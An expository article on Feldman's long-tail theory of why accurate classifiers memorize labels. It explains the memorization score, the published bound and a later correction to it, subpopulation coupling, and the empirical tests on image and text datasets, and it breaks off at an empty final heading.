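# Feldman's long-tail theory of why learning requires memorization

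## The puzzle of fitting useless labels, and how memorization is measured

The long-tail theory of memorization explains why the most accurate machine-learning classifiers fit nearly every label in their training data, including labels that look worthless. Feldman, then at Google Research, proposed it in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). He argued that when many kinds of input are rare, a learner must memorize some useless labels to come close to the best achievable accuracy, because it cannot tell them from useful ones.

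A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as "bird" to a photograph. A learning algorithm takes a training set of n labeled examples and outputs a classifier. The classifier's training error is the share of those n examples that it mislabels. Its generalization error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source. Researchers estimate this error on a test set of examples not used in training. The generalization gap is the generalization error minus the training error.

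### Fitting labels that carry no information

Image classifiers of the 2010s typically reached 95–100% accuracy on their training sets, even where test accuracy was often only 50–80%. Large datasets always contain some wrong labels and some very unusual images, so a classifier with near-perfect training accuracy has fitted those too. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed how far this fitting can go by training ordinary networks on standard datasets whose labels had been replaced with random ones. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 10 classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. The rows below are for Inception-family networks.

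| Data | Regularizers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, true labels | random crops, weight decay | 100.0% | 89.05% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | none | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, true labels | augmentation, dropout, weight decay | 92.18% | 77.84% |
| ImageNet, true labels | none | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random labels | dropout, weight decay | 91.18% | 0.09% |
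| ImageNet, random labels | none | 95.20% | 0.11% |

A random label has no connection to its picture, so a network can reliably predict the label only after training on it. Test accuracy on random labels is therefore no better than chance.

The classical account of learning predicts that a well-tuned learner should not fit useless labels. It treats learning as a balance between training error and the complexity of the classifier, and regularization is any technique that keeps the complexity down. Weight decay penalizes large weights, dropout switches off random units during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the images. Suppose one photograph of a cat among 50,000 images is labeled "truck". To fit that label, the classifier needs an exception for a single picture, which lowers the training error by 1/50,000 but raises the complexity, so a well-tuned learner should not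 make the exception. The standard error bounds lead to the same conclusion. As Feldman notes, fitting an arbitrary label worsens the average-stability term in such a bound by at least 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, and this cancels the reduction in training error.

Regularization raises test accuracy on ImageNet from 59.80% to 77.84%. But the network still fitted 91% of a million random labels when trained with dropout and weight decay, so regularization at the strength normally used does not stop a network from fitting meaningless labels.

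Perfect fitting is not limited to neural networks. Random forests and AdaBoost, two older methods that combine many simple classifiers, reach their best accuracy on many problems while fitting the training data perfectly. Boosting and nearest-neighbor methods tend to fit all their training data even though they do not use gradient descent. This counts against the explanation that perfect fitting merely makes stochastic gradient descent (the usual way to train a network, by small corrections) run faster. Zhang and colleagues also found that random labels slow training by only a small constant factor.

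### Harmless is not the same as necessary

Researchers call a perfect fit to the training set interpolation, and a large literature shows that it can be harmless. Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, studied linear regression with more features than data points and proved that the minimum error added by fitting noise falls to zero as the number of features grows. Other work shows limits. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) describes a "tempered" regime, where the excess error stays proportional to the error that no predictor can avoid, and *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all the harmlessness results for neural networks concern data with far more dimensions than examples. Even the strongest of these results would not answer Feldman's question of why the best classifiers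 on real benchmarks interpolate, because in the problems studied, some algorithm that does not fit everything does at least as well. An answer has to show that leaving labels unfitted makes a learner less accurate.

Cheng and Barber (2026), in *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, credit Feldman with starting the study of whether memorization is necessary. Results for linear regression suggest that the answer depends heavily on what the learner can assume in advance. Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, proved that when the label noise has a small variance σ², an estimator with optimal predictions must have training error of order σ⁴, far below the noise itself. Cheng and Barber extended this to almost arbitrary prior knowledge. They showed that memorization is necessary when the prior is uninformative and the noise is low, but that overfitting is harmful when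 the prior points to a simple underlying structure, such as only a few features mattering, unless the noise is extremely low. Feldman's theory concerns classification, where the relevant prior knowledge is about how common the different kinds of input are.

### Rare kinds of input

Images labeled "bird" show many species, photographed from different angles, in close-up, in foliage or against the sky. Feldman models a class as a mixture of such subpopulations, which are groups of similar inputs that share a label. Most of them are rare. A distribution is long-tailed when its rare subpopulations together make up a substantial share of the data.

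Real datasets are long-tailed wherever someone has annotated them finely enough to check. Feldman reproduces a plot of the number of examples per object class in SUN, a benchmark for detecting objects in scenes, which shows a long tail of classes with few examples each. A companion plot shows the same kind of distribution within the classes "bus" and "person", where a few patterns of which parts are visible account for many of the examples and a long tail of other patterns accounts for the rest. Datasets with more than 10,000 fine-grained labels are also long-tailed, and their labels often subdivide a coarser class, as bird species subdivide "bird". This evidence is somewhat indirect, because the subpopulations that matter to a learner depend on how it represents images internally and need not match any category a person would name.

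Feldman argues that when the training set holds exactly one example of a subpopulation, the learner cannot tell whether that subpopulation has frequency around 1/n, in which case memorizing the label will help on new data, or is so rare that memorizing it will barely help. In a long-tailed distribution, the subpopulations with frequency around 1/n together make up enough of the distribution that ignoring them noticeably raises the generalization error. To get close to the best achievable error, a learner therefore has to memorize the labels in both cases.

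The same reasoning justifies fitting a wrong label when that label is still the learner's best guess, which may be the case if the mislabeled image is the only one of its kind. If the image belongs to a subpopulation with plenty of other examples, those examples reveal the right label, and memorizing the wrong one is unnecessary and may be harmful. Feldman believes that benchmark noise is low and falls mostly on atypical images, and that this is why algorithms tuned on benchmarks memorize so aggressively. Cheng and colleagues conclude that overfitting to noise may look benign partly because benchmarks contain little noise, since dataset builders often withhold images on which annotators disagree.

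### The memorization score

So far "memorize" has been an informal word. Feldman, who knew of no earlier formal definition for labels, supplied one. Write A for the learning algorithm, S for the training set, and S∖i for the training set without its i-th example, an input xᵢ with label yᵢ. If h is the classifier that A outputs, then

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S∖i].

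The probabilities are over the algorithm's randomness, such as a network's starting weights and the order of the examples. In principle, one could measure the score by training a hundred networks with the example and a hundred without it, then comparing how often each group outputs yᵢ. Doing this for every example in a dataset takes far too much computation, so practical estimates use a shortcut. The score lies between −1 and 1 and is rarely negative in practice. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed constant, for instance 0.5.

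Three examples with invented numbers show how the memorization score behaves. The first is a photograph of a sparrow on a branch, one of hundreds like it in the dataset. Networks trained with it label it correctly with probability 0.99, and networks trained without it do so with probability 0.98, so its score is 0.01. The second is the dataset's only picture of a bittern among reeds, seen from behind. The probabilities are 0.95 with the example and 0.10 without it, so its score is 0.85. The third is a picture of a cat mislabeled "truck". Networks trained with it output "truck" with probability 0.90. Networks trained without it nearly always output "cat", and the probability of "truck" is 0.02, so its score is 0.88.

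The bittern and the cat both count as memorized, but only the bittern is likely to help with new pictures, and we can't tell this from their scores of 0.85 and 0.88. *SoK*, a survey by Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), similarly points out that mislabeled examples and useful examples of rare subpopulations are statistically indistinguishable during training. Telling them apart requires measuring influence, which is the change in accuracy on a test example when the algorithm trains with a given training example rather than without it.

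The definition of the memorization score implies that the probability of getting example i wrong after training on S equals the probability of getting it wrong after training on S∖i, minus the score. For the bittern, that is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. So an algorithm that cannot predict a label from the other examples can fit it only by memorizing it. The obstacle may be statistical, if the other examples do not determine the label, or computational, if a simple rule exists but the algorithm has no feasible way to find it.

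But a low score is ambiguous. A heavily regularized network might output "truck" for the cat with probability 0.03 if it trained on the cat and 0.02 if it didn't. The score would be 0.01, the same as the sparrow's, even though this network never fitted the cat's label.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) objects that Feldman's memorization score in effect measures generalization: whether a model can classify an example correctly from the rest of the training set. It proposes measuring how accurately a network predicts random labels attached to the training images, and reports no correlation between the two measures. The objection correctly describes the score for networks that fit almost everything. Their probability of classifying an example correctly after training on it is close to 1 for every example, so the score is just the chance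 of failing on that example without having seen it. Feldman's argument needs this measure because it concerns labels that a learner can get right only by memorizing them. Accuracy on random labels instead measures a network's capacity to store arbitrary facts.

### The average score is the generalization gap

If the n examples are independent draws from a distribution P, the average score over all i and over the random choice of S is approximately the expected generalization gap, which is accuracy on the training set minus accuracy on new examples from P.

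The first probability in the definition averages to the training accuracy, which is 1 minus the expected training error. For the other one, notice that S∖i is a random training set of n − 1 examples and that (xᵢ, yᵢ) is a fresh draw from P, independent of it. Testing a classifier from S∖i on example i is therefore an honest test on new data, and this probability averages to 1 minus the expected generalization error with n − 1 training examples. Subtracting gives

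expected average score = expected generalization error (n − 1 examples) − expected training error (n examples).

Lemma 4.2 in the January 2021 version of Feldman's paper reverses the sign of the right-hand side, which would make a large gap correspond to negative memorization; the order above is correct. The mismatch between n − 1 and n examples is negligible in practice, typically less than 1/n. In *Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting*, Assylbekov and Takhanov (2026) found an error in Feldman's central theorem, but it does not affect the definition or the identity, because neither assumes anything about frequencies.

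We can use the identity to estimate average scores from the results of Zhang and colleagues, if we treat each run as representative. Without regularization, the ImageNet network had a gap of 99.53 − 59.80, or about 40 percentage points, so its average score was about 0.40. With all the regularizers on, the average was about 0.14. On random ImageNet labels, it was 0.95.

An average of 0.40 does not determine how the scores are spread over the examples. Every image could score exactly 0.40, and then none would pass the 0.5 threshold. But since no score exceeds 1, at least about a fifth of the images must score above 0.25. Partly because an average cannot identify individual memorized examples, Usynin and colleagues criticize earlier work that defined memorization as the generalization gap.

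The score is also closely related to leave-one-out stability, a classical measure of how much an algorithm's output at a training point changes when that point is removed from the training set. Feldman's version of stability averages the absolute value of the same difference in probabilities that defines the score. The average score is therefore at most the stability value, and the two are equal when no score is negative. Despite the name, a large stability value means an unstable algorithm. Statisticians have long used stability to prove that the gap between an algorithm's training and test error is small. But the gap can be small even when both errors are high, and stability alone does not determine whether a larger gap is worth accepting for a lower generalization error.

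### Labels and contents

Memorization here concerns only labels. A label carries at most 3.3 bits of information when there are ten classes and about 10 bits when there are a thousand, so an algorithm can memorize the bittern's label without storing anything like the picture. An algorithm can also store a picture without memorizing its label in this sense. For example, a nearest-neighbor classifier stores every training image in full, but the sparrow's score can still be close to zero because the neighboring sparrows would produce the same prediction without it.

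Memorization of the content of examples needs its own measure, most naturally the number of bits of information a model retains about its training data. In 2020, Brown and colleagues, including Feldman, extended the necessity argument to this kind of memorization for specially constructed problems, such as predicting the next symbol in a sequence. Feldman et al. (2025) proved in *Trade-Offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* that, for other problems, an accurate algorithm must retain a number of bits proportional to d when only a constant number of d-dimensional examples is available. With more examples, the required number of bits falls at a rate that depends on the problem. Attempts to extract training text from a language model aim to recover this content, and a high label memorization score is not evidence that they would succeed.

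## Why rare examples must be fitted: the model, the bound and its 2026 correction

Feldman uses a simplified model to calculate how much accuracy a learner loses by leaving labels unfitted. The model has N possible inputs, or points, with no notion of similarity between them. Each point represents a whole subpopulation.

A learning problem is generated by randomly drawing the points' frequencies and their labels. For the frequencies, each point independently draws a number from a list π of N numbers, called the frequency prior, and dividing each draw by the sum of all the draws gives the point's probability. The labels are drawn from a separate prior, independently of the frequencies. The learner then receives n examples. It may have access to both priors, but it is not told which points are common. All errors below are averages over these draws.

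Under the simplest label prior, each point's label is an independent fair coin flip. A learner can then only guess the label of a point it has not seen, because the labels of other points carry no information about it.

### Two kinds of rare point

Feldman illustrates the argument with a prior that has only two levels. Half of the distribution consists of n/2 points of frequency 1/n, and the other half consists of n²/2 points of frequency 1/n². If n is 10,000, the first half has 5,000 points that each appear about once per training set, and the second has 50 million that each have a one in 10,000 chance of appearing at all.

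About 5,000 of the 10,000 examples come from the very rare group, and nearly all of them are singletons. Each point in the other group appears exactly once with probability e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, which adds about 1,840 singletons. So a point seen once has probability e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + 1) ≈ 27% of being atypical, and worth memorizing, and is otherwise an outlier. The learner cannot tell the two apart from the data, because the points have no structure and the labels are independent of the frequencies.

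With fair-coin labels, the best possible algorithm has an error of about 34%, all of it from guessing on points that never appeared. If a learner also guesses on the singletons, its error rises by about 9 percentage points. Nearly all of that increase comes from the 1,840 atypical points. A learner that knew the true frequencies could ignore the 5,000 outliers and raise its error by only 0.0025 percentage points. Without that knowledge, it has to memorize the labels of all 5,000 outliers as well to be sure of getting the 1,840 useful ones.

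Feldman also uses this prior to explain why standard error bounds imply that algorithms should not fit singletons. A bound that does not use the frequency prior must hold even when every singleton is an outlier, and in that case memorizing singletons gains almost nothing. Standard analyses also compare an algorithm with a perfect predictor, which has zero error here, although no algorithm can get below 34% error from this much data.

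### The theorem as published

Feldman's Theorem 2.3 puts a price on each observed point that a classifier gets wrong:

excess error ≥ Σ_ℓ τ_ℓ · (number of points seen ℓ times that the classifier mislabels).

The price of a singleton is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where α is the normalized frequency of a single point. For points seen ℓ times, the powers are ℓ + 1 and n − ℓ in the numerator, and ℓ and n − ℓ in the denominator. The factor α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the probability that a point of frequency α appears exactly once. τ₁ is therefore the expected frequency of a point, given that it appeared once. In the two-level example it is about 0.27/n.

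The proof relies on labels and frequencies being independent, so the learner can infer each separately from the data. A classifier's expected error is then the sum, over all points, of the point's expected frequency given the data times the probability that the classifier mislabels it. Without label noise, the learner knows the label of every point it has seen. The best algorithm therefore outputs the known label for each seen point and the most likely label for each unseen point, which it can do without knowing the frequency prior. Any algorithm that mislabels a seen point adds that point's expected frequency to its error.

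All of this is correct, but the last step of the proof wrongly sets the expected frequency of a point seen ℓ times equal to τ_ℓ. The size of τ₁ still matters because τ₁ gives the right average over training sets.

### Why frequencies near 1/n matter most

A point of frequency x/n appears exactly once with probability about x·e⁻ˣ. This is 37% for x = 1, but only 1% for x = 0.01 and 0.05% for x = 10. Common points nearly always appear more than once, and very rare ones usually don't appear at all. Most of the total probability of singletons therefore comes from points with frequencies around 1/n.

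Feldman proves this in both directions. If a share w of the distribution lies at frequencies between 1/(3n) and 2/n, then τ₁ is at least w/(5n). If there is a wide enough gap in the frequencies around 1/n, τ₁ is negligible. For example, let n = 50,000, and suppose half of the distribution lies at frequencies below 1/(2n²) and the other half above about 25/n. Around half of the training examples are then singletons, but missing all of them adds at most 1/n to the error. Having many rare points therefore makes memorization necessary only if some of them are common enough to come up again.

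Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i, leaves no such gap. Let H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, so that the i-th frequency is 1/(iH), and let c = n/(N·H), the expected number of appearances of the rarest point. Replacing sums with integrals gives

singletons as a share of the training set ≈ E₁(c)/H,

n·τ₁ ≈ e⁻ᶜ/E₁(c),

where E₁(c) is the exponential integral, the integral of e⁻ˣ/x from c to infinity. For N = n = 50,000, H is about 11.4 and c about 0.088. Multiplying the two expressions gives the total frequency of the singletons, e⁻ᶜ/H, or about 8%. A learner that guesses on all of them gets half of that wrong with two equally likely classes and nine tenths of it with ten. Feldman reports several of the figures below, and the rest follow from the formulas.

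| | N = n = 50,000 | N = 100,000, n = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singletons, share of training set | 17% | 35% |
| n·τ₁ | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Best achievable error, two classes | 8.5% | 17% |
| Excess error from guessing on singletons, two classes | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Best achievable error, ten classes | 15% | 31% |
| Excess error from guessing on singletons, ten classes | 7.2% | 7.4% |

The second setting has twice the share of singletons, but failing to fit each one adds half as much error relative to 1/n, so the total added error hardly changes. A Zipf distribution has about equal weight in every band of frequencies (such as 1/n to 2/n, or 2/n to 4/n), so changing the sample size changes which band matters, but that band still has about the same weight.

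### When the label may be wrong

A learner should fit a label that may be wrong only if that label is still its best guess, which depends on the noise rate and on the evidence from other examples. Suppose there are two classes, and the learner estimates from the other examples that an image is a cat with probability 0.9 and a truck with probability 0.1, but the image is labeled "truck". If 5% of labels are flipped, the image is a truck with probability 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045) ≈ 0.68, and the learner should fit the label. If 20% are flipped, the probability falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 0.31, and the learner should not fit it. The two classes are equally likely at a noise rate of 10%.

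Feldman's version of the theorem for noisy labels multiplies the price of a missed singleton by a confidence margin:

conf = max{0, Pr[the observed label is right] − Pr[the likeliest other label is right]}.

The January 2021 version of the paper has "min" where the proof requires "max". With "min", the margin could never be positive and the bound would be vacuous.

When the other examples contain no information about a singleton's label, the observed label remains much more likely to be right than any other, even under heavy noise. Suppose a random label replaces the true one in 20% of cases, and all ten classes are equally likely beforehand. The observed label is right with probability 0.82, and each other label with probability 0.02. The margin is 0.8, so failing to fit a singleton adds 80% as much expected error as it would without noise.

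### The error in the theorem

In October 2026, Assylbekov and Takhanov showed that the theorem is false as stated. Earlier work had treated it as settled. For example, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, credit Feldman with proving that memorization is unavoidable for samples in the tail.

τ₁ is the expected frequency of a point given how often that point appeared. But the learner also sees how often every other point appeared, and since the frequencies add up to 1, those counts carry information about this point too. Feldman's proof assumes that once we fix one point's frequency, the relative weights of the others behave like fresh draws from the list.

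Assylbekov and Takhanov's counterexample has three points, three training examples and the list (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). A point has a normalized frequency of 1/2 only if the value drawn for it is 1/2 and the values drawn for the other two points are both 1/4. Those two points are then equally common, whereas one could be twice as common as the other if their values were drawn afresh.

This makes the bound fail. If all three points appear once, each has an expected frequency of 1/3, by symmetry. If one appears once and another twice, the expected frequency of the singleton is 0.3302. The published coefficient, τ₁ = 0.3317, is an average over the two cases. One counterexample is a learner that fits every label, except that it flips the singleton's label when another point appears twice. It guesses on unseen points, which is optimal for fair-coin labels. Its excess error is 0.3302 times the probability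 that one point appears once and another twice, but the theorem's lower bound is 0.3317 times the same probability.

The discrepancy here is under half a percent, but it can be much larger. Assylbekov and Takhanov also construct a sequence of priors, still with three points, in which two of the three numbers on the list shrink as n grows. The learner errs only when one point appears once and another appears n − 1 times. The single appearance is compatible with all three points being equally common, which would give the singleton a frequency of 1/3. The other point's n − 1 appearances make that very unlikely, but τ₁ does not account for them. The published bound exceeds the true excess error by a factor that grows like (4/3)ⁿ and is about 1,235 at n = 32, so no constant factor can correct the theorem for all priors. But the prior in this construction changes with n, the pattern becomes ever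 rarer, and both the bound and the true excess error shrink to zero. The construction does not show a large error for any fixed long-tailed distribution.

### The corrected bound

The repair is to use the expected frequency given the whole sample. Write q_x for the expected frequency of point x given all the counts. Assylbekov and Takhanov prove that

excess error = Σ (seen points) q_x · Pr[the classifier mislabels x] + Σ (unseen points) q_x · (accuracy lost by not predicting the likeliest label).

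This holds for every learner and every dataset when labels are noiseless. Dropping the second sum gives the lower bound that replaces Feldman's.

Under Feldman's frequency model, q_x depends only on how often x appeared and on how many points appeared zero times, once, twice and so on. All singletons in a training set therefore have the same expected frequency. This preserves the theory's central idea, because the training set still gives a learner no reason to skip one singleton rather than another. The penalty for skipping a singleton varies only between training sets.

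The coefficients don't vary with the sample, and the published values are correct, when the raw weights follow a gamma distribution or when all points are equally common. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, restate the faulty step for general priors, but their main results hold for equally common subpopulations, where the expected frequency is 1/N whatever the sample. They also describe a more extreme version of the two-level prior, for which the coefficients can vary with the sample.

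Assylbekov and Takhanov trace the error through the rest of Feldman's paper. The extension to subpopulations fails in the simplest case, where each subpopulation is a single point. The theorem for noisy labels and the bounds for memorization-limited and differentially private learners use the faulty step, so their proofs need repair, though there isn't a counterexample to every one. The formula for the number of singletons and the lower bound on τ₁ itself don't depend on that step.

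### What still holds on average

Assylbekov and Takhanov leave open whether Feldman's conclusions hold for Zipf and other fixed long-tailed priors. The corrected formula is enough to show that they hold for many learners under these priors. The argument below is not in their paper.

Let K be the number of singletons in the training set and M their total frequency. Assylbekov and Takhanov prove that E[M] = τ₁·E[K], so τ₁ is correct on average as the excess error per missed singleton. Suppose a learner misses every singleton with the same probability p, whatever the sample. The corrected bound then gives an excess error of at least p·E[M] = p·τ₁·E[K], the same as Feldman's averaged bound for singletons. A learner that guesses on all singletons meets this condition, with p = 1/2 for two classes and 9/10 for ten, so the excess errors in the Zipf table still hold. The result about gaps around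 1/n also holds for every learner, because missing some singletons can't add more error than missing all of them.

The argument also covers memorization-limited learners, whose memorization score never exceeds a bound γ, if the labels are independent and all m classes are equally likely. Without the singleton in its training set, such a learner predicts the singleton's label correctly with probability 1/m, averaged over the possible labels. With it, the probability is at most 1/m + γ. The learner therefore misses the singleton with an average probability of at least 1 − 1/m − γ, whichever points are in the sample. Since q_x doesn't depend on the labels, we can average over them first, and the excess error is at least

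(1 − 1/m − γ) · τ₁ · E[K].

In the Zipf setting with N = n = 50,000, ten classes and γ = 0.5, this comes to 3.2 percentage points. For other label priors the argument is incomplete, because a singleton's label may be easier or harder to predict depending on which other points are in the sample.

The published averaged bound can fail for singletons only if the learner errs mainly on training sets whose singletons have a lower expected frequency than usual. For the Zipf prior, that expected frequency seems to vary little. When N = 50,000, the sum that normalizes the frequencies typically varies by about 11% from one learning problem to the next, which changes the average frequency of a singleton by only about 4%. This is an estimate, and proving a bound for every learner would require controlling q_x across all the training sets on which the learner might err.

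## From the abstract model to real data: subpopulations, influence and experiments

In the discrete model, fitting a point helps because the same point may come up again. Photographs rarely repeat exactly, because any one image has almost zero probability. Feldman illustrates the problem by changing any trained classifier's answers on the training images only. The new classifier fits none of its training data, but its generalization error is practically the same as before. Changing those answers to the correct labels instead would make any classifier fit all of its training data. So the bound can apply to images only if fitting one image also changes the predictions on similar images.

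### Subpopulation coupling

Feldman therefore replaces each point with a subpopulation of inputs. The subpopulations do not overlap, and their frequencies come from the same kind of prior as before. He then assumes subpopulation coupling, which means that a classifier's prediction on a training example resembles its predictions across that example's subpopulation. When a subpopulation has one training example, a number λ₁ between 0 and 1 gives the strength of the coupling. The probability of any prediction differs by at most 1 − λ₁ between that example and a random member of its subpopulation.

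Suppose a learner mislabels its only training example from a subpopulation with probability p. Coupling implies that it mislabels a random new member with probability at least p − (1 − λ₁). If λ₁ is 0.9, a learner that always gets the training example wrong also gets at least 90% of the subpopulation wrong, and one that gets it wrong half the time gets at least 40% wrong. The added error is the probability of mislabeling a new member times the subpopulation's expected frequency, given the whole sample. For the bound on new members, Feldman's theorem uses λ₁p, which would give 45% in the second case, slightly more than the definition of coupling guarantees.

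The algorithm isn't given the subpopulations, so coupling has to come from the geometry of the data. The clearest case is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. If all members of a subpopulation are closer to each other than to any point outside it, a single example determines the prediction for the whole subpopulation, and λ₁ is 1. Feldman also proves strong coupling for linear classifiers with a nearly maximal margin, provided that members of a subpopulation point in similar directions and are nearly orthogonal to the span of the examples from other subpopulations. The orthogonality condition requires more dimensions than examples.

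Feldman argues only that the theory plausibly extends to neural networks, because their last hidden layer behaves somewhat like both kinds of classifier. Experiments are needed to test whether fitting one unusual photograph helps a network classify similar photographs.

### What the theory predicts

The lower bound is hard to test because no one can observe the frequency prior of a real dataset, but the theory also makes a prediction about individual images. If a memorized training image is the only representative of its subpopulation, removing it should make the network fail on test images from that subpopulation and have little effect on others. There should be many such pairs of training and test images, and most of the affected test images should depend on just one training image.

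Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, ran the first test of this prediction. They measured the influence of training example i on test example j, which has input x′ⱼ and label y′ⱼ:

infl(A, S, i, j) = Pr[h(x′ⱼ) = y′ⱼ, training on S] − Pr[h(x′ⱼ) = y′ⱼ, training on S∖i].

The memorization score is the influence of an example on itself.

Even if the theory is right, most memorized images should have no counterpart in the test set. CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A subpopulation that appears once per 50,000 images therefore has on average 0.2 images in the test set. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images, so a subpopulation that appears once per 1.28 million images has on average about 0.04 images in its test set.

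### Estimating influence without millions of runs

Retraining without each example in turn takes about 100 runs per example for a standard deviation of 0.1, or 5 million runs for a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang used a shortcut:

1. Draw a random 70% of the training set and train a network on it.
2. Repeat this thousands of times with new random subsets. They trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100, another 4,000 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, and 2,000 for ImageNet.
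3. For each training example, divide the networks into those that trained on it and those that did not. For CIFAR-100, this gives about 2,800 and 1,200 networks.
4. Compare how often each group labels that example correctly. The difference estimates its memorization score.
5. Make the same comparison on each test example to estimate influence.

The saving comes from reusing every network for every example. With 4,000 networks, the standard error of each estimate is at most about 0.017.

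However, the method estimates a slightly different quantity, the average effect of an example when a random 30% of the data is missing. Suppose a training image has one close lookalike, and training on either is enough for the network to label both correctly. Removing only the image would change nothing, so its exact memorization score is 0. But in the experiment the lookalike is also missing 30% of the time, so the estimate is about 0.3. With two lookalikes it drops to 0.09. An image with a moderate estimate may therefore have a lookalike, while an estimate near 1 means that the rest of the data doesn't help the network classify the image.

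### What Feldman and Zhang found

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had an estimated memorization score of at least 0.3. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 images, or 36%, scored at least 0.25. Images with scores near 0 were typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabeled. Memorization was much rarer in MNIST, which has little variety and thousands of examples per class.

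Removing the 32% of ImageNet images with the highest memorization scores lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, modestly more than the 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. A random 32% contains only about a third of the memorized images, so if only those images mattered and their benefits added up, random removal would have lowered accuracy by about 1.1 points. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from having less data in general. But the memorized images include mislabeled ones and outliers, which should be useless under the theory, so the theory does not predict a large difference. The experiment also measures the value of the images rather than the value of fitting their labels, since a network could learn useful features from an image whose label it never fits.

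As a more specific test, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
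| Test images with only one high-influence training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

In both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nearly nine in ten of the affected test images depended strongly on just one training image, as the theory predicts. The number of affected images is also roughly plausible. If all 18,099 memorized CIFAR-100 images were sole representatives of subpopulations with frequency 1/n, about 3,600 test images would have a memorized counterpart, whereas the experiment found 888. Outliers, weak coupling and influences below the threshold could all contribute to the shortfall.

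Feldman and Zhang then removed the influential training images from CIFAR-100, at most 1,015 of the 50,000, and retrained. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images paired with them fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost, so almost all the benefit of these training images came from classifying their counterparts correctly. But Feldman and Zhang had selected the training images for their effect on this same test set. On a fresh test set, many of them would have no counterpart and removing them would probably lower accuracy less, while other memorized images would matter.

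They also tried to save time by training only the last layer, using features from a network already trained on the full dataset. This was 720 times faster, but only 38 images had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained the whole network. The features of an unusual image were already close to those of its class, so most of the memorization must happen in the earlier layers.

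### Near-duplicates and thresholds

CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicate images, some of them split between the training and test sets. Feldman and Zhang found that influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken together. Memorizing such images helps a network because of how the dataset was built, and may not help it on new data. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and those pairs mostly showed similar scenes from different sources. The researchers judged this by inspecting the pairs themselves, although they tried to avoid cherry-picking by publishing pairs taken at regular intervals from the ranking.

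*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* reports a test on a version of CIFAR-100 in which new images replace the duplicated test images. Suppressing memorization did less harm on this version than on the original, so duplicates explain part of the apparent benefit of memorization on CIFAR-100.

The number of pairs also depends on the thresholds. Feldman and Zhang chose 0.15 for influence because it gave fairly stable results. Two independent runs of 2,000 networks produced 1,095 and 1,062 pairs in CIFAR-100, with about 82% of each set appearing in the other. Other network architectures produced similar sets of memorized images and pairs, especially when their accuracy was similar. The counts are best read as the number of strong effects that the method could detect reliably, since a rare image that raises accuracy on its counterpart by 10 percentage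 points would fall below the threshold.

### Tests on language

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, looked for the same pattern in three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. They used influence functions rather than retraining the model thousands of times. These functions use a model's gradients to estimate how its prediction would change if one training example counted slightly less.

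The memorized reviews were atypical. Positive phrases made up 23% of the phrases in negative reviews on average, but 36% in the most memorized tenth. One of these reviews praises a film's "tremendous promise" before condemning it. In the sentence task, one of the most memorized examples depended on recognizing that playing a keyboard can mean playing the piano, and this pair of words appeared only twice in the training data.

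Removing the most memorized 30% of the reviews lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, while random removal lowered it by 0.70. The other two tasks showed the same tendency. This extends the removal result to text, but Zheng and Jiang did not look for pairs of training and test examples. Influence functions also assume a convex loss, which neural networks do not have, so the individual scores are less reliable than those from retraining.

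In *Long-Tail Theory Under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023), Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues compared a linear classifier with a more flexible one. In their mathematical model, one class has a small second cluster on the far side of the other class. A linear classifier cannot get this cluster right without getting other examples wrong, however much data it has, while a classifier that fits the cluster separately can. On the film reviews, a fully trained network's advantage over a linear classifier shrank slightly as they removed the most memorized examples. But the mathematical result is more about flexibility than memorization. In their standard simulation, the small cluster supplies about 350 of the 7,000 training examples, so a learner can recognize it as a pattern without memorizing any single label.

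In 2023, Chiyuan Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues extended the memorization score to language models by comparing a model's accuracy on a document with and without that document in the training data.

### Suppressing memorization during training

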